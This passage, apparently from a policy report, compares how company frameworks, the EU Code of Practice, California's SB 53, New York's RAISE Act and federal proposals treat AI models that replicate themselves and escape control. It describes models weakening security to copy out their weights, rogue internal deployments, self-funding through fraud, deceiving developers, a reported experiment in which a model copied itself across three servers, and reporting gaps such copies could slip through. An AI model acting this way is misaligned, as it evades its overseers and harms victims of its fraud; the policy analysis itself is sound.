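In its own example, METR suggests two tiers for loss of control, one for automated AI research and one for sabotage. Replication has no tier of its own but is covered under sabotage, which includes a model weakening security so that it can copy itself out, or setting up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. The suggested safeguards include weight security strong enough to stop this, limited permissions for agents, and regular searches of code and training data for signs of sabotage.

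The security rules don't require a developer to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This exception makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model. It makes less sense for a model that might copy itself out for its own reasons, since the availability of a better model would not change those reasons.

### California and New York

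California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, with most of the duties falling on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

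- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last item covers rogue replication most directly, and the second would cover agents that fund themselves through fraud. But both apply only when the harm comes from one incident. If 10,000 copies each stole $200,000 from different victims, the total would be $2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or thousands.

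California also sets the bar for catastrophe far lower than the companies do:

| Document | Harm that counts as catastrophic or severe |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
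| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

Anthropic writes that its policy uses the term in its plain meaning and that it deals with California's definition in separate documents.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The state doesn't set risk thresholds or approve models. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

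New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request, or its weights escaping, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor brought the final law much closer to California's. It adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

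### Federal proposals

No federal law covers this risk yet. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from Transformer, compares the three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a model that escapes its developer's control, because it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders.

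In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal that would require developers to test for four risks, including loss of control, to publish the results, and to bring in an independent evaluator. An agency could stop further releases if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also points out that a model that is safe to release "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied".

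In November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on the speed of AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Like Anthropic's own thresholds, the proposal emphasizes self-improvement over replication, for which it has no separate rule.

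### What happens if a model can sustain itself

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model can earn its running costs, replace lost servers and make working copies of itself. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have required the company to stop developing the model unless it could reduce the risk. Its 2025 framework required nothing specific unless the model also crossed a threshold for hacking, weapons or self-improvement. Anthropic's current policy wouldn't automatically require a safeguard either. If Anthropic were already using the model internally and judged that it significantly raised the risk from misalignment, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days.

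The legal duties depend on whether the model merely has the ability or a copy has actually left:

| Rules | A test finds the ability | A copy gets out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must include it in its loss-of-control assessment and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | The developer must report the loss of the weights within five days |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must follow its own framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use | The developer must report within 15 days if somebody is hurt, or if the model deceived it in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
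| New York's RAISE Act | The developer must follow its own framework | The developer must report similar incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | The developer must publish its test results and get an independent assessment | The developer must report within 15 days, even if nobody is hurt |

California's law counts the theft or escape of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might not have to report a model that quietly copied itself to a rented server and started selling translations, unless the model had deceived the developer in the process. There could be many copies by the time the model hurt somebody. Anthropic's proposal would close this gap, and so would the stricter version of New York's bill, from before the governor negotiated weaker terms.

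The size limits leave out other models altogether. A common rule of thumb puts the computing used in training at six operations per weight for each token of training text. If Palisade's 27-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for earlier models in the series, its training took about

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

This model was trained with a little over half the computation set as the EU's limit and about a seventeenth of California's, yet it copied itself across three servers in a row. The European Commission can place smaller models under the stricter rules individually, but California's law doesn't allow this. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a limit based on what a model can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. For replication, lawmakers would then have to choose a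 test and a passing score, as Anthropic did in 2023.
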